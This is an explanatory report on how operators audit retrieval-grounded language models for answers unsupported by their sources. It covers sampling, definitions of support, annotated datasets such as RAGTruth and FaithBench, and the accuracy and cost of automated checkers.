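# Finding where a grounded language model stops following its sources: sampling its answers and checking them

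## Grounded language models and how their answers are audited

A grounded language model receives documents with each question and is meant to answer from them. Search assistants work this way, as do many tools that companies use to answer questions from their own manuals, policies and case files. The documents the model receives for an answer are that answer's source. Usually the two agree, but sometimes the answer includes a date or condition that isn't in the source, and it reads as smoothly as the rest. An operator who wants to know how often this happens in a running service has to audit it by comparing a sample of answers with their sources and inferring from the sample how the whole service is doing. Most of the difficulty is in working out how many answers the operator must check, and how well, to notice a given problem in a given time.

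Testing before launch cannot replace checking a model's answers after launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: pre-launch tests mostly run in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and a model can respond differently to the same input at different times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It also describes a field without agreed methods, in which some practitioners at the workshops were unsure what they should measure.

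### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. For Claude models, the software picks only from the most likely tokens, typically enough of them to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Because tokens are picked at random, the same question can get different answers.

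Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the standard way to give a model relevant documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever turned each question into a list of numbers and returned the five or ten chunks whose stored lists matched it best. A second model, the generator, then wrote an answer from the question and the retrieved text. Current systems follow the same steps, usually with a general-purpose language model as the generator and the passages pasted into its prompt, the text it receives before writing.

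For a question Q, retrieved passages C and an answer that consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) gives the writing step as a product:

P(answer | Q, C) = P(a₁ | Q, C) × P(a₂ | a₁, Q, C) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, Q, C)

Each token depends on the question, the passages and the tokens already generated. The passages only make some tokens more likely than others, and what the model learned in training still influences the answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it. They counted this as an advantage, which is reasonable for a quiz, but the same behavior causes problems for an operator who has promised answers from the documents.

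Suppose someone asks a gym's assistant whether members can get their money back if they cancel. The retriever finds the right passage in the membership rules: "Members who cancel in writing within 14 days of joining receive a full refund." The assistant answers: "Yes. Cancel in writing within 30 days of joining and you will receive a full refund, paid within five working days." The passage supports the full refund and the requirement to cancel in writing. The 30-day limit contradicts the passage, and the five-working-day payment period does not appear in it.

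Each of these four statements is a claim, a statement that a reader can check on its own. A claim is unsupported if the source contradicts it or does not establish it. What counts as establishing a claim is harder to decide than the gym example suggests. An answer with at least one unsupported claim is unfaithful. Researchers often call unsupported claims hallucinations. The word also has looser uses, but here it means only unsupported claims.

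The claim that the gym pays within five working days may be true, but the source still doesn't support it. Faithfulness means agreement with the source, while factuality means agreement with the world. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for judging a grounded model by its source alone. Their example is a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so the answer has to follow the retrieved policy, even if the model learned something different in training. Judging by the source alone also lets a reviewer settle every claim by reading the retrieved text.

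Real cases resemble the gym example. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. One of its sources reports that a woman could go to prison for 15 years. The model's answer gave the 15 years correctly but added an arrest date, March 26, that the source doesn't support.

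### The audit, step by step

An audit starts with the log, where the operator stores each question, the answer and the exact text of the passages that the model received, preferably along with the time and the versions of the model and prompt. The log needs the full passages, even though they are long and the documents are already in the company's files, because those files change. Lewis and colleagues presented this as a strength of RAG, since the operator can update the answers by swapping the document collection, without retraining the model. Suppose the gym extends its refund period from 14 to 30 days in June. A reviewer who checks May's answers against the rules in July will pass any that wrongly said 30 days and fail any that correctly said 14. Storing only the document's name does not help if someone has edited the document since, and repeating the search does not help if the retriever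 has changed.

Participants in the workshops of Rao and colleagues said that logging across distributed infrastructure was difficult, and asked how anyone could review logs without invading users' privacy. When Claude's answers got worse in 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the faults, especially conversations that users had not reported.

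Next the operator draws an audit sample, the set of deployed answers that will go to the checker. The sampling rate is the share of all deployed answers in that sample. Databricks' *Set up production monitoring*, the documentation of one commercial tool, recommends a rate of 5% to 20% when the checker is an expensive language model, and 100% for critical matters such as safety. The draw must be random if the sample is to represent the service. Many sensible reviews are not random because they have another aim. The team behind *MATRI* (2026), a multilingual maternal-health assistant, reviewed conversations every week after filtering them and removing duplicates. The reviewers wanted to find recurring faults and did not try to derive an error rate. Their sample could have given a misleading rate, because once duplicates are removed, a question that 500 people asked counts no more than a question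 that one person asked.

A checker is a program or model that compares an answer with its source and flags unsupported claims. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes a document and a claim and returns a verdict, faithful or not, with an explanation. Checkers work in several different ways, and all of them make mistakes, so people have to verify some of the verdicts.

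In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used a checker to compare a model's claims about heart disease with the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. The model wrote its first answers without seeing the guidelines, so it was not grounded, but the checking step is the same as for a grounded model. They reviewed by hand all 606 claims that the checker flagged on its first pass. Only 284 were true hallucinations. The checker was wrong about 235, and the remaining 87 were due to other sources or other editions of a guideline. An internist who had not seen the verdicts also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted. From this review, they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were hallucinations the checker had missed (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Reviewers need to check both flagged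 and accepted claims, because rereading only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed hallucinations. The audit depended on a log that recorded a verdict, a cited passage and a reason for every claim.

Human annotators also miss hallucinations. Yu and colleagues re-annotated part of RAGTruth and found 1.68 times more cases of hallucination than the original labels contained.

The operator estimates the error rate from the verified results. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a financial service in Korea. Human assessors judged 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as faulty in some way. Experts inspected 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 hallucinations, or 51.6%. If the same share holds for all 960, about 495 of the 2,265 answers, or 21.9%, were hallucinations. This estimate assumes that the 434 were typical of the 960 and that the 1,305 unflagged answers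 contained no hallucinations. If some of the unflagged answers did, the real rate was higher. However, the hallucination count includes wrongful refusals and off-topic answers, which may contain no unsupported claims.

The operator then corrects a document, repairs the retriever, rewrites the instructions, or goes back to an earlier version of the model. Databricks also lets operators run a new checker over old records in the log, so they can look for a newly discovered fault in answers from months ago.

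### What "begins" and "sampling" can mean

The question of where a model begins to hallucinate may be about a position in an answer. The gym's assistant followed its source as far as "within" and went wrong at "30". *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) defines the onset of hallucination in an answer as the first unsupported token, and studies how many more tokens the model produces before an alarm is raised. This is the relevant sense for a program that monitors an answer while the model is still writing it.

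The question may also be about a condition, meaning a kind of question or source with which unsupported claims become common. Missing evidence is an obvious example. Of the 224 hallucinations that Cho and colleagues confirmed, 65 (29%) were answers to questions that the retrieved passages could not answer, where the assistant should have declined. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, lists passages that are on the right topic but lack the needed fact, documents that conflict with each other, and long inputs in which the model overlooks information in the middle. A model with such a weakness may have had it from the start.

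The question may also be when a service's error rate, steady for months, began to rise. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists different prompts, different users, a changed document collection and an updated model as the likely causes. Two incidents at Anthropic illustrate the problem, though both concerned the general quality of answers and not faithfulness. On 5 August 2025 a routing error began to affect about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change on 29 August caused more requests to be misrouted, and in the worst hour of 31 August the error affected 16% of requests. Users had been complaining since early August, but at first Anthropic could hardly tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026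 made the company's programming tool worse, and its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problem.

"Sampling" also has two meanings. In an audit, it means choosing some of the deployed answers to check. It can also mean drawing several answers to the same question to see whether they agree, which this report calls repeated sampling. SelfCheckGPT, a repeated-sampling method that the experiments in *LatentAudit* (2026) include as a baseline, compares an answer with ten others that the model produced from the same question and passages. The operator learns about one question from these answers, but would learn a little about the whole service from an audit sample of ten.

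### How good a checker is

A checker that gives yes-or-no verdicts has a sensitivity, the share of unfaithful items it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of faithful items it flags. Mulakkayala and colleagues ran a detector on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. Human annotators had marked 943 of them as unfaithful, and the detector flagged 740 of those, a sensitivity of 78.5%. It also flagged 176 of the 1,757 faithful answers, a false-positive rate of 10%. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unfaithful answers are. It was 81% here, where more than a third of the answers were unfaithful. Where unfaithful answers are rarer, false alarms make up more of the flags, even if the checker's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same.

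Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and the operator picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more unfaithful items but raises more false alarms. AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a checker's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful item scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

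A checker can have a high AUC and still give poor verdicts. Mulakkayala and colleagues also used a checker for single claims, with an AUC of 0.881. At their chosen threshold, it flagged 2,584 of the claims they could match to the annotations, but only 1,035 of these (40%) overlapped with anything the annotators had marked. Part of that gap may be due to the annotators, given what Yu and colleagues found in the same collection. Itkin objects to using AUC for token-by-token checkers for a different reason, which is that it measures how well they judge the average token but not how soon they react once the unsupported text has begun.

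The example from here on is an invented assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day. Of these, 2% are unfaithful, but the operator does not know this rate. The operator randomly samples 1% of the answers and runs them through a checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The sensitivity is close to that of the RAGTruth detector and the false-positive rate is half as high, so the invented checker is, if anything, better than the real one.

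## What it means for a source to support a claim

A source supports a claim if a careful reader who had only that source would accept the claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test for annotators, who put "according to the source" in front of the claim and judge whether the resulting sentence is right. For example, "According to the membership rules, members who cancel in writing within 14 days of joining receive a full refund" passes, but the same sentence with "30 days" fails because the limit in the rules is 14 days.

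In their formal definition, a claim s made at time t is attributable to a set of passages P if and only if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s", reading s as of time t.

The claim s must make sense on its own, but answers often don't. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old", the annotator must first write out the full claim, "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". Annotators see the question at this stage but not the source, because readers who can see the source tend to fill in whatever the answer left vague. The time t matters for claims such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". A source that dates his death to November 2001 supports that claim in an answer from 2021 but not in one from 2010.

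The test is strict. If the source gives only 1904 as the date the New York subway opened, the claim that it opened in late 1904 fails. Human writing often fails too. When annotators applied the test to 200 summaries that journalists had written for their own news articles, only 54% of the ones they could interpret passed. The definition also doesn't specify how confident the hearer must be or what a "generic" hearer knows. Rashkin and colleagues concede that annotators differ in background and expertise, and these differences cause much of the disagreement between annotators.

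### Faithful answers can be false

The test doesn't check whether the source is correct, so an answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. Suppose the gym's assistant retrieves a timetable that says the pool opens at 6 a.m. on weekdays and 7 a.m. on Sundays. Last month the staff moved the Sunday opening to 8 a.m. but didn't update the timetable.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The pool opens at 6 a.m. on weekdays." | "The pool opens at 7 a.m. on Sundays." |
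| **Unfaithful** | "The pool opens at 8 a.m. on Sundays." | "The pool opens at 5 a.m. on weekdays." |

An audit against the sources checks whether the sources support an answer (the rows of this table), not whether the answer is true (the columns). If the model repeats the timetable's wrong Sunday opening time of 7 a.m., the audit records no error, even though a member who arrives then finds the door locked. Only correcting the timetable will help. The answer "8 a.m. on Sundays" would be correct, but it counts as an error because the model cannot have got it from the timetable and may guess wrong next time. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example, in which the true statement "water is odorless" is a hallucination because the passage states that water has a smell.

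### Contradiction and addition

A claim can fail the test because the source rules it out or because the source is silent. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, define the difference in logical notation. D is the source document, E is knowledge of the outside world, and D ⊨ s means that s follows from D. Apart from ambiguous sentences, every factual sentence s then belongs to one of four classes:

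- supported: D ⊨ s
- contradicting: D ⊨ not-s
- out-dependent: s does not follow from D alone, but D and E together ⊨ s
- fabricated: neither s nor not-s follows from D, and s does not follow from D and E together

Out-dependent and fabricated sentences are both additions to the source. Other researchers call contradictions "intrinsic" hallucinations and additions "extrinsic" ones. In the gym's answer, payment within five working days was an addition. The 30-day limit was a contradiction, because Ding and colleagues treat the ordinary conventions of language as part of the document. In strict logic, the rule promises a refund to members who cancel within 14 days and leaves open what happens on day 20, but a careful reader takes a stated limit as the limit.

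A reviewer can prove a contradiction by pointing to one sentence of the source. To show that a claim is an addition, the reviewer has to read the whole source and find no support for it, which takes longer and is easier to get wrong. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found many more additions than contradictions, especially when models answered questions.

### Hard cases

**Common knowledge.** One article that Ding and colleagues used reports that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. A model's summary said he won the Masters Tournament. Golf followers know that the green jacket goes to the Masters winner, but the article doesn't mention this, so a reader with only the article would not accept the claim. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences they labeled were "out-dependent", meaning that they relied on outside knowledge in this way. It is hard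 to draw a clear line around these cases, since even working out that "his album" means George Harrison's album takes some knowledge of the world. A sensible policy is to allow knowledge that any speaker of the language would supply without noticing, and to label the remaining cases separately so that the operator can count them as supported or unsupported.

Some claims require arithmetic on figures in the source. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader needs outside knowledge to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Small errors in calculations are easy to overlook. Yu and colleagues found an answer that reported "100 passengers and 5 crew" when its source said that an illness had affected 100 people,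 of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew.

A source may not support a claim that drops one of its qualifiers. In an example from the FaithBench team, "The Earth was believed flat" does not support "The Earth was flat". If the gym's assistant leaves out "in writing", its claim includes members who cancel by phone, whom the rules don't cover. An answer can just as easily drop words that express uncertainty. Yu and colleagues describe an article that discussed whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation, and an answer that presented the article's tentative reasoning as settled fact.

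Sources can disagree with each other. Suppose the assistant retrieves the membership rules, which give 14 days, and an old help page that gives 30. A careful reader would accept neither figure without comment, so the supported answer reports the conflict. The logical definitions of support fail here, because a contradiction entails every claim. Ding and colleagues therefore removed self-contradictory documents from their collection, and Bao and colleagues also removed inconsistent passages from theirs, so neither collection can show how well checkers or annotators handle such sources.

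An answer that matches an outdated passage is still faithful to it, and the error lies in the document collection. But if the passage gives a date, as in "prices as of January 2024", and the answer states the price without that date, the model has dropped a qualifier.

An answer can repeat its source accurately and still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a student asks a gym's assistant about refunds. The retrieved text contains a 14-day refund rule and, further down, a sentence that excludes student memberships. The assistant repeats only the 14-day rule, word for word. The source supports that claim on its own, but as a reply to this student it implies that the student can get a refund, which the source does not support. Rashkin and colleagues count an output as unsupported if it lacks important context, and they had annotators judge whole summaries because statements that are accurate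 separately can mislead in combination. A checker that takes claims one at a time, without the question, will miss this kind of error. If an omission makes an answer less useful but not misleading, the answer is incomplete rather than unsupported.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that must cite their sources, separates reference errors from content errors. In a reference error, the cited work does not exist or its details are wrong. In a content error, the work exists but does not support the claim. One example cites the real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, for the claim that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. If a grounded model's log records the passages it retrieved, a few lines of code can catch many reference errors by checking whether the cited passage is among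 them. To catch a content error, a person or a model has to read the passage. A citation can also point to the wrong passage when another retrieved passage supports the claim. The claim is then faithful to the source as a whole, but a user who follows the link won't find the supporting text.

### RAGTruth and FaithBench

Much of what researchers know about checkers comes from answers that people have labeled by hand. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues set 2,965 tasks of three kinds: answering an everyday question from three web passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and reviews, and summarizing a news article. Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) did every task, producing 17,790 answers. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported spans in each answer, and answers on which they differed considerably got a third review. At least one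 unsupported span was found in 43.1% of all the answers, 29.1% of the answers to questions and 68.6% of the business descriptions.

Each span has one of four labels, which combine the kind of error with how easy it is to see.

| Label | In the source | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 injured people reached Kathmandu, most of them by road | The team "airlifted" 500 injured people |
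| Subtle conflict | A ban on "disparaging" trademarks | A ban on "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | "Amazing happy hour" | A happy hour every day from 4 to 7 p.m. |

The invented happy-hour times do not look especially subtle, and the distinction between "evident" and "subtle" is probably less reliable than the one between conflict and addition.

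FaithBench is smaller and deliberately harder. Bao and colleagues took 75 passages and 750 summaries of them, written by ten models from eight families. They chose passages where several automatic checkers had disagreed about the summaries, reasoning that human effort is wasted on obvious errors. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans as questionable, benign or unwanted. A questionable span is one that people may reasonably classify differently, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes. A benign span is clearly an addition, but common sense or world knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it, as when "President Biden" becomes "Joe Biden". Any other unsupported span is unwanted. A summary takes the label of its worst span.

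### How far annotators agree

RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers, but their agreement on which spans were at fault was lower, at 78.8%. Bao and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.749 for telling fully consistent summaries from unwanted ones, 0.679 with benign as a third class, and 0.582 when benign summaries counted as consistent and questionable ones formed the third class. These figures follow a round of discussion, before which alpha was as low as 0 in some cases.

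The two sets of figures are on different scales. If both RAGTruth annotators flagged about 43% of answers, they would agree on 51% by chance alone, and their 91.8% agreement would correspond to a chance-corrected score of roughly 0.83. That is still higher than FaithBench's, as expected with easier material.

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong. A later project, RAGTruth++, had annotators recheck 408 of the RAGTruth answers, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. In the relabeling already mentioned, which covered 2,675 answers, Yu and colleagues found unsupported spans in 676 that the original annotators had passed as clean, a quarter of the total. The most common type of new span was a generalization beyond the source, such as "a common route" for what the source had called the easiest place to enter a country. The errors they describe are real, but their labels aren't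 neutral either, because a language model picked out the cases for review and the reviewers were developing their own checker.

Whether a source is judged to support a claim also depends on the judge's training and expertise. When Rashkin and colleagues compared their trained annotators with two experts on 100 examples, the experts were stricter. In one example, a document credited a charity to "mayer", and the answer credited it to John Mayer. The annotators accepted this, but the experts objected that "mayer" might be someone else.

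Adding more labels does not remove the problem, because someone has to define them. Ding and colleagues criticize FaithBench's "benign" label for depending on what a reader finds acceptable. They cite a passage about the 46th year of the Booker Prize, which a model summarized as the 2014 prize. The passage does not give the year, but all of FaithBench's annotators marked the summary as consistent. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer collection, TRIVIA+, with up to six annotations per answer. Its annotations sort sentences into supported, contradicted, not mentioned and "supplementary", and supplementary sentences count as faithful.

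### The error rate depends on what counts

FaithBench shows how much these choices matter, because the same summaries yield three different error rates.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% | 54.7% | 68.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |

The rates are high because Bao and colleagues selected difficult cases, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Counting benign spans along with unwanted ones also changes the ranking of the ten models. Claude-3.5-Sonnet falls from joint third to seventh, and GPT-3.5-Turbo overtakes GPT-4o.

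In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues counted additions as hallucinations even if they might be true, but gave those that might be true an extra label. These make up 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans (13.5%), and 846 of the 2,927 in question answering (29%). Another label covers empty fields in the business data, which some models treat as "no". If the field for outdoor seating was empty and the answer said the restaurant had none, the annotators marked a hallucination. Such cases account for 209 of GPT-4's 354 unsupported spans in the business descriptions.

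Newer models are affected too. Ding and colleagues classed 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences as unfaithful and another 16% as uncertain, mostly because they depended on outside knowledge. A strict reviewer could count both groups as unfaithful and report 22%.

The invented assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and the 2% counted as unfaithful include those with only benign additions. Suppose that two in five of these 200 answers contain nothing worse than a benign or questionable span, which is about Claude-3.5-Sonnet's proportion in FaithBench. A lenient reviewer would then find 120 unfaithful answers a day, or 1.2%. If a strict reviewer took over, the measured rate would rise by two-thirds with no change in the model. The operator should therefore define "unfaithful" in writing before taking the first sample, and relabel some old answers whenever the definition changes.

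### Faithfulness and obedience

Fan and colleagues argue that faithfulness, or how closely a model keeps to the documents it was given, does not cleanly measure how prone the model is to hallucinate, because it also depends on whether the model follows the instruction to use only those documents. A model that adds a correct fact from memory has not followed that instruction, but it has not made anything up.

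RAGTruth partly supports this. Its question-answering prompt told models to base their answers strictly on the three passages and to decline if the passages were not enough. The 846 possibly true additions all broke that instruction, and some may have had no other fault. The prompt for news summaries had no such restriction, but annotators applied the same standard to the summaries.

The reply is that an operator who deploys a grounded model wants this obedience, for the same reasons Yu and colleagues give for judging answers by their source alone. Niu and colleagues add that models often get detailed facts wrong when they rely on memory. A customer who reads about a refund period can't tell whether the model remembered it correctly or invented it, and the company may have to honor it either way. The reply seems right for auditing a service. The objection is stronger when someone uses faithfulness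 scores to rank models by their general tendency to invent. It also shows that deleting the instruction to use only the documents can raise the error rate on its own.

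## How an answer is checked against its source

A person can apply a written definition of support to a few answers, but an audit may need hundreds of these judgments a day, so operators leave most of them to an automated checker. Some checkers give the whole answer a single score. Others test each claim separately, which takes more steps but makes it easier to see why an answer failed.

### Checking claim by claim

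Suppose a student asks the gym's assistant about joining, and the retriever returns three passages:

- A: "Student membership includes the pool and the sauna."
- B: "The pool opens at 6 a.m. on weekdays."
- C: "All members may bring one guest a month free of charge."

The assistant answers: "Student membership includes the pool. It opens at 6 a.m. on weekdays, so student members can swim from then. They can also bring two guests a month for free."

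The checker first splits the answer into claims, usually with a language model. The answer's second sentence contains two claims, the opening time and the conclusion about student members. The splitter also replaces pronouns, so "It opens at 6 a.m." becomes "The pool opens at 6 a.m." If the splitter replaced "It" with "student membership" instead, no passage would support the claim, and the checker would wrongly flag the answer.

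In RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' checker, the splitter must keep negations, quantities, times and expressions of uncertainty. Like the annotators in Rashkin and colleagues' test, it works without the source at this stage.

Next, the checker looks for the passages that are relevant to each claim. With three short passages, it can compare every claim with every passage. For longer sources, Yu and colleagues cut the text into windows of 25 sentences, each overlapping the next by 10, and compare every claim with every window.

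For each pair, the checker scores whether the claim follows from the passage, a relation called entailment. Entailment runs in one direction. "I am in California" entails "I am in the United States", but not the reverse. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) uses this example to illustrate HHEM, a scoring model from the software company Vectara. With "I am in the United States" as the source and "I am in California" as the response, the score is 0.3, meaning a 30% probability that the response is consistent with the source. HHEM did better in that study when the source text included the user's question, probably because answers often leave out information already in the question.

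Finally the checker combines the scores. Write e(P, c) for the score of passage P on claim c. A common rule gives each claim its highest score over all passages, and gives the answer the score of its weakest claim:

support(c) = max over passages P of e(P, c)

score(answer) = min over claims c of support(c)

With invented but plausible scores, the gym's answer comes out like this:

| Claim | A | B | C | Highest |
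|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student membership includes the pool | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The pool opens at 6 a.m. on weekdays | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Student members can swim from 6 a.m. on weekdays | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Student members can bring two guests a month for free | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The answer scores 0.04, below the threshold of 0.5, so the checker flags it as unfaithful. This is correct, because passage C allows only one guest.

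### When support is spread over two passages

The checker also wrongly rejected the third claim. Passage A gives student members access to the pool and passage B gives the opening time, so a reader with both would accept the claim. But neither passage supports the claim alone, so even its highest score against a single passage was low. The mistake did no harm here because the answer's last sentence was unfaithful anyway. Without that sentence, the answer would have been entirely faithful, but the checker would still have flagged it with a score of 0.41.

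Joining all the passages and scoring each claim once against the whole text works for three sentences. Over dozens of sentences, according to Yu and colleagues, a model that reads everything in one pass can miss subtle contradictions, so RT4CHART checks each claim against short windows of the source and also against the full text. In their example, a claim says that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the source limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third, two sentences further on, gives the seven days. When the checker reads two sentences at a time, it labels the claim "not in context" for every window. It then reads the full source, combines the three sentences and accepts the claim.

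When Yu and colleagues added the second, full reading, sensitivity rose from 65.5% to 71.8% on RAGTruth++ and from 88.1% to 92.0% on RAGTruth-Enhance, their own relabeled collection. The share of flags that were correct fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.5% on RAGTruth++ and from 81.1% to 78.1% on RAGTruth-Enhance. So the full reading seems to have caught wrongly accepted claims more often than it cleared wrongly rejected ones.

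Taking the highest score can also mislead when passages disagree. In the earlier example, the outdated help page gives the claim of a 30-day refund period a high score, and the current rules don't lower it. RT4CHART instead passes a claim to the second reading as contradicted if any window contradicts it, even if another window supports it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can lead RT4CHART to flag faithful answers when the source is repetitive or inconsistent.

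Taking the lowest claim score also makes long answers more likely to fail. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent. A faithful answer with eight claims then has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of a false alarm. To keep the false-positive rate on such answers at the invented checker's 5%, a checker could wrongly reject at most 0.64% of supported claims. Real mistakes within one answer probably tend to occur together, which would lower the 15% somewhat.

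### Whether splitting is worth the trouble

RT4CHART outperformed a single prompt slightly at judging whole answers and by much more at locating the unsupported text. Yu and colleagues wrote the single prompt to ask the same model, GPT-4o mini, to list the unsupported passages directly. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and sensitivity. For whole answers in RAGTruth++, RT4CHART's F1 was 0.776 and the single prompt's was 0.727. For locating the unsupported text, the figures were 0.404 and 0.081.

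Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 fill in missing references or split claims into smaller facts before ten checkers judged them. No checker's average score changed by more than about half a point. But their items were already claims, each paired with a document, so there was less to split than in a whole answer. Splitting seems more useful for showing a reviewer which sentence to look at than for deciding whether an answer needs review.

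RT4CHART costs about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini ($27.93 for 2,675 answers). Checking all 10,000 of the invented assistant's daily answers would cost $104, and checking the sample of 100 would cost about $1. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive model, sensitivity rose above 98% on both collections, but precision fell to 66% on RAGTruth-Enhance. The stronger model raised F1 on one collection and lowered it on the other.

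### Language models as judges and small trained classifiers

The simplest checker to set up is a general-purpose language model prompted with the source, the claim or answer, and a request for a verdict. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". A trained classifier is a smaller model that does only this task, which it learns from labeled examples.

Si and colleagues compared both kinds on 12 collections that covered summaries, dialogue, answers from retrieved text and claims that need several steps of reasoning to check. They used a cleaned version of the collections because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original items ambiguous and another 6.6% mislabeled. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful items, on a scale of 0 to 100.

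| Checker | Kind | Macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | classifier, 8 billion parameters | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | judge | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning first | judge | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| MiniCheck | classifier, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, answering directly | judge | 76.8 | $0.80 |
| GPT-4o | judge | 76.1 | $7.30 |
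| AlignScore | classifier, 355 million parameters | 75.6 | not given |

Letting DeepSeek's model reason before giving its verdict added 7.6 points and raised the cost by half. Most operators could expect a smaller gain from rewording a prompt.

MiniCheck, from 2024, showed that a small classifier could match the large judges of its day. Its developers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 35,000 examples written by a much larger model. FaithLens follows the same approach with stricter control of the training data. Si and colleagues had DeepSeek's reasoning model judge and explain claims whose correct labels they already knew. They discarded examples with a wrong verdict, examples whose explanation did not make the correct verdict more likely, and examples that added little variety. This filtering cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000, and without it FaithLens scored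 only 81.2. A second training stage rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that also led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

FaithLens's average score is 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.2's, a difference too small to matter given how many labels were doubtful before the cleaning. On RAGTruth, the part of the test most relevant to grounded models, FaithLens scored 86.8, below GPT-5.2 (89.2) and about level with MiniCheck (86.9). It did much better than MiniCheck on HoVer (82.9 against 74.9), a collection of claims that, like the third claim in the gym example, require combining several facts.

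The stronger case for FaithLens is its price. If each answer has eight claims, checking all 10,000 of the invented assistant's daily answers would cost about $1,000 with GPT-5.2 and about $7 with FaithLens. The $7 covers only rented computing time, at $0.80 per GPU-hour, and leaves out the labor of running the model.

HHEM is also a small trained classifier, and it often scores a whole answer in one step. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that it detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, both now out of date. Yu and colleagues ran HHEM on their two collections with Vectara's recommended threshold of 0.5. On RAGTruth++, every answer it flagged was unfaithful, but it flagged only 26.9% of the unfaithful answers. On RAGTruth-Enhance, 89.4% of the answers it flagged were unfaithful, and it flagged 60.8% of the unfaithful answers. RT4CHART caught far more unfaithful answers on both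 collections, but the comparison favors it somewhat because Yu and colleagues made the RAGTruth-Enhance labels themselves.

HHEM's high precision suggests that an operator with this kind of material could also flag answers that score somewhat above 0.5.

### Judges that see labeled answers to the same source
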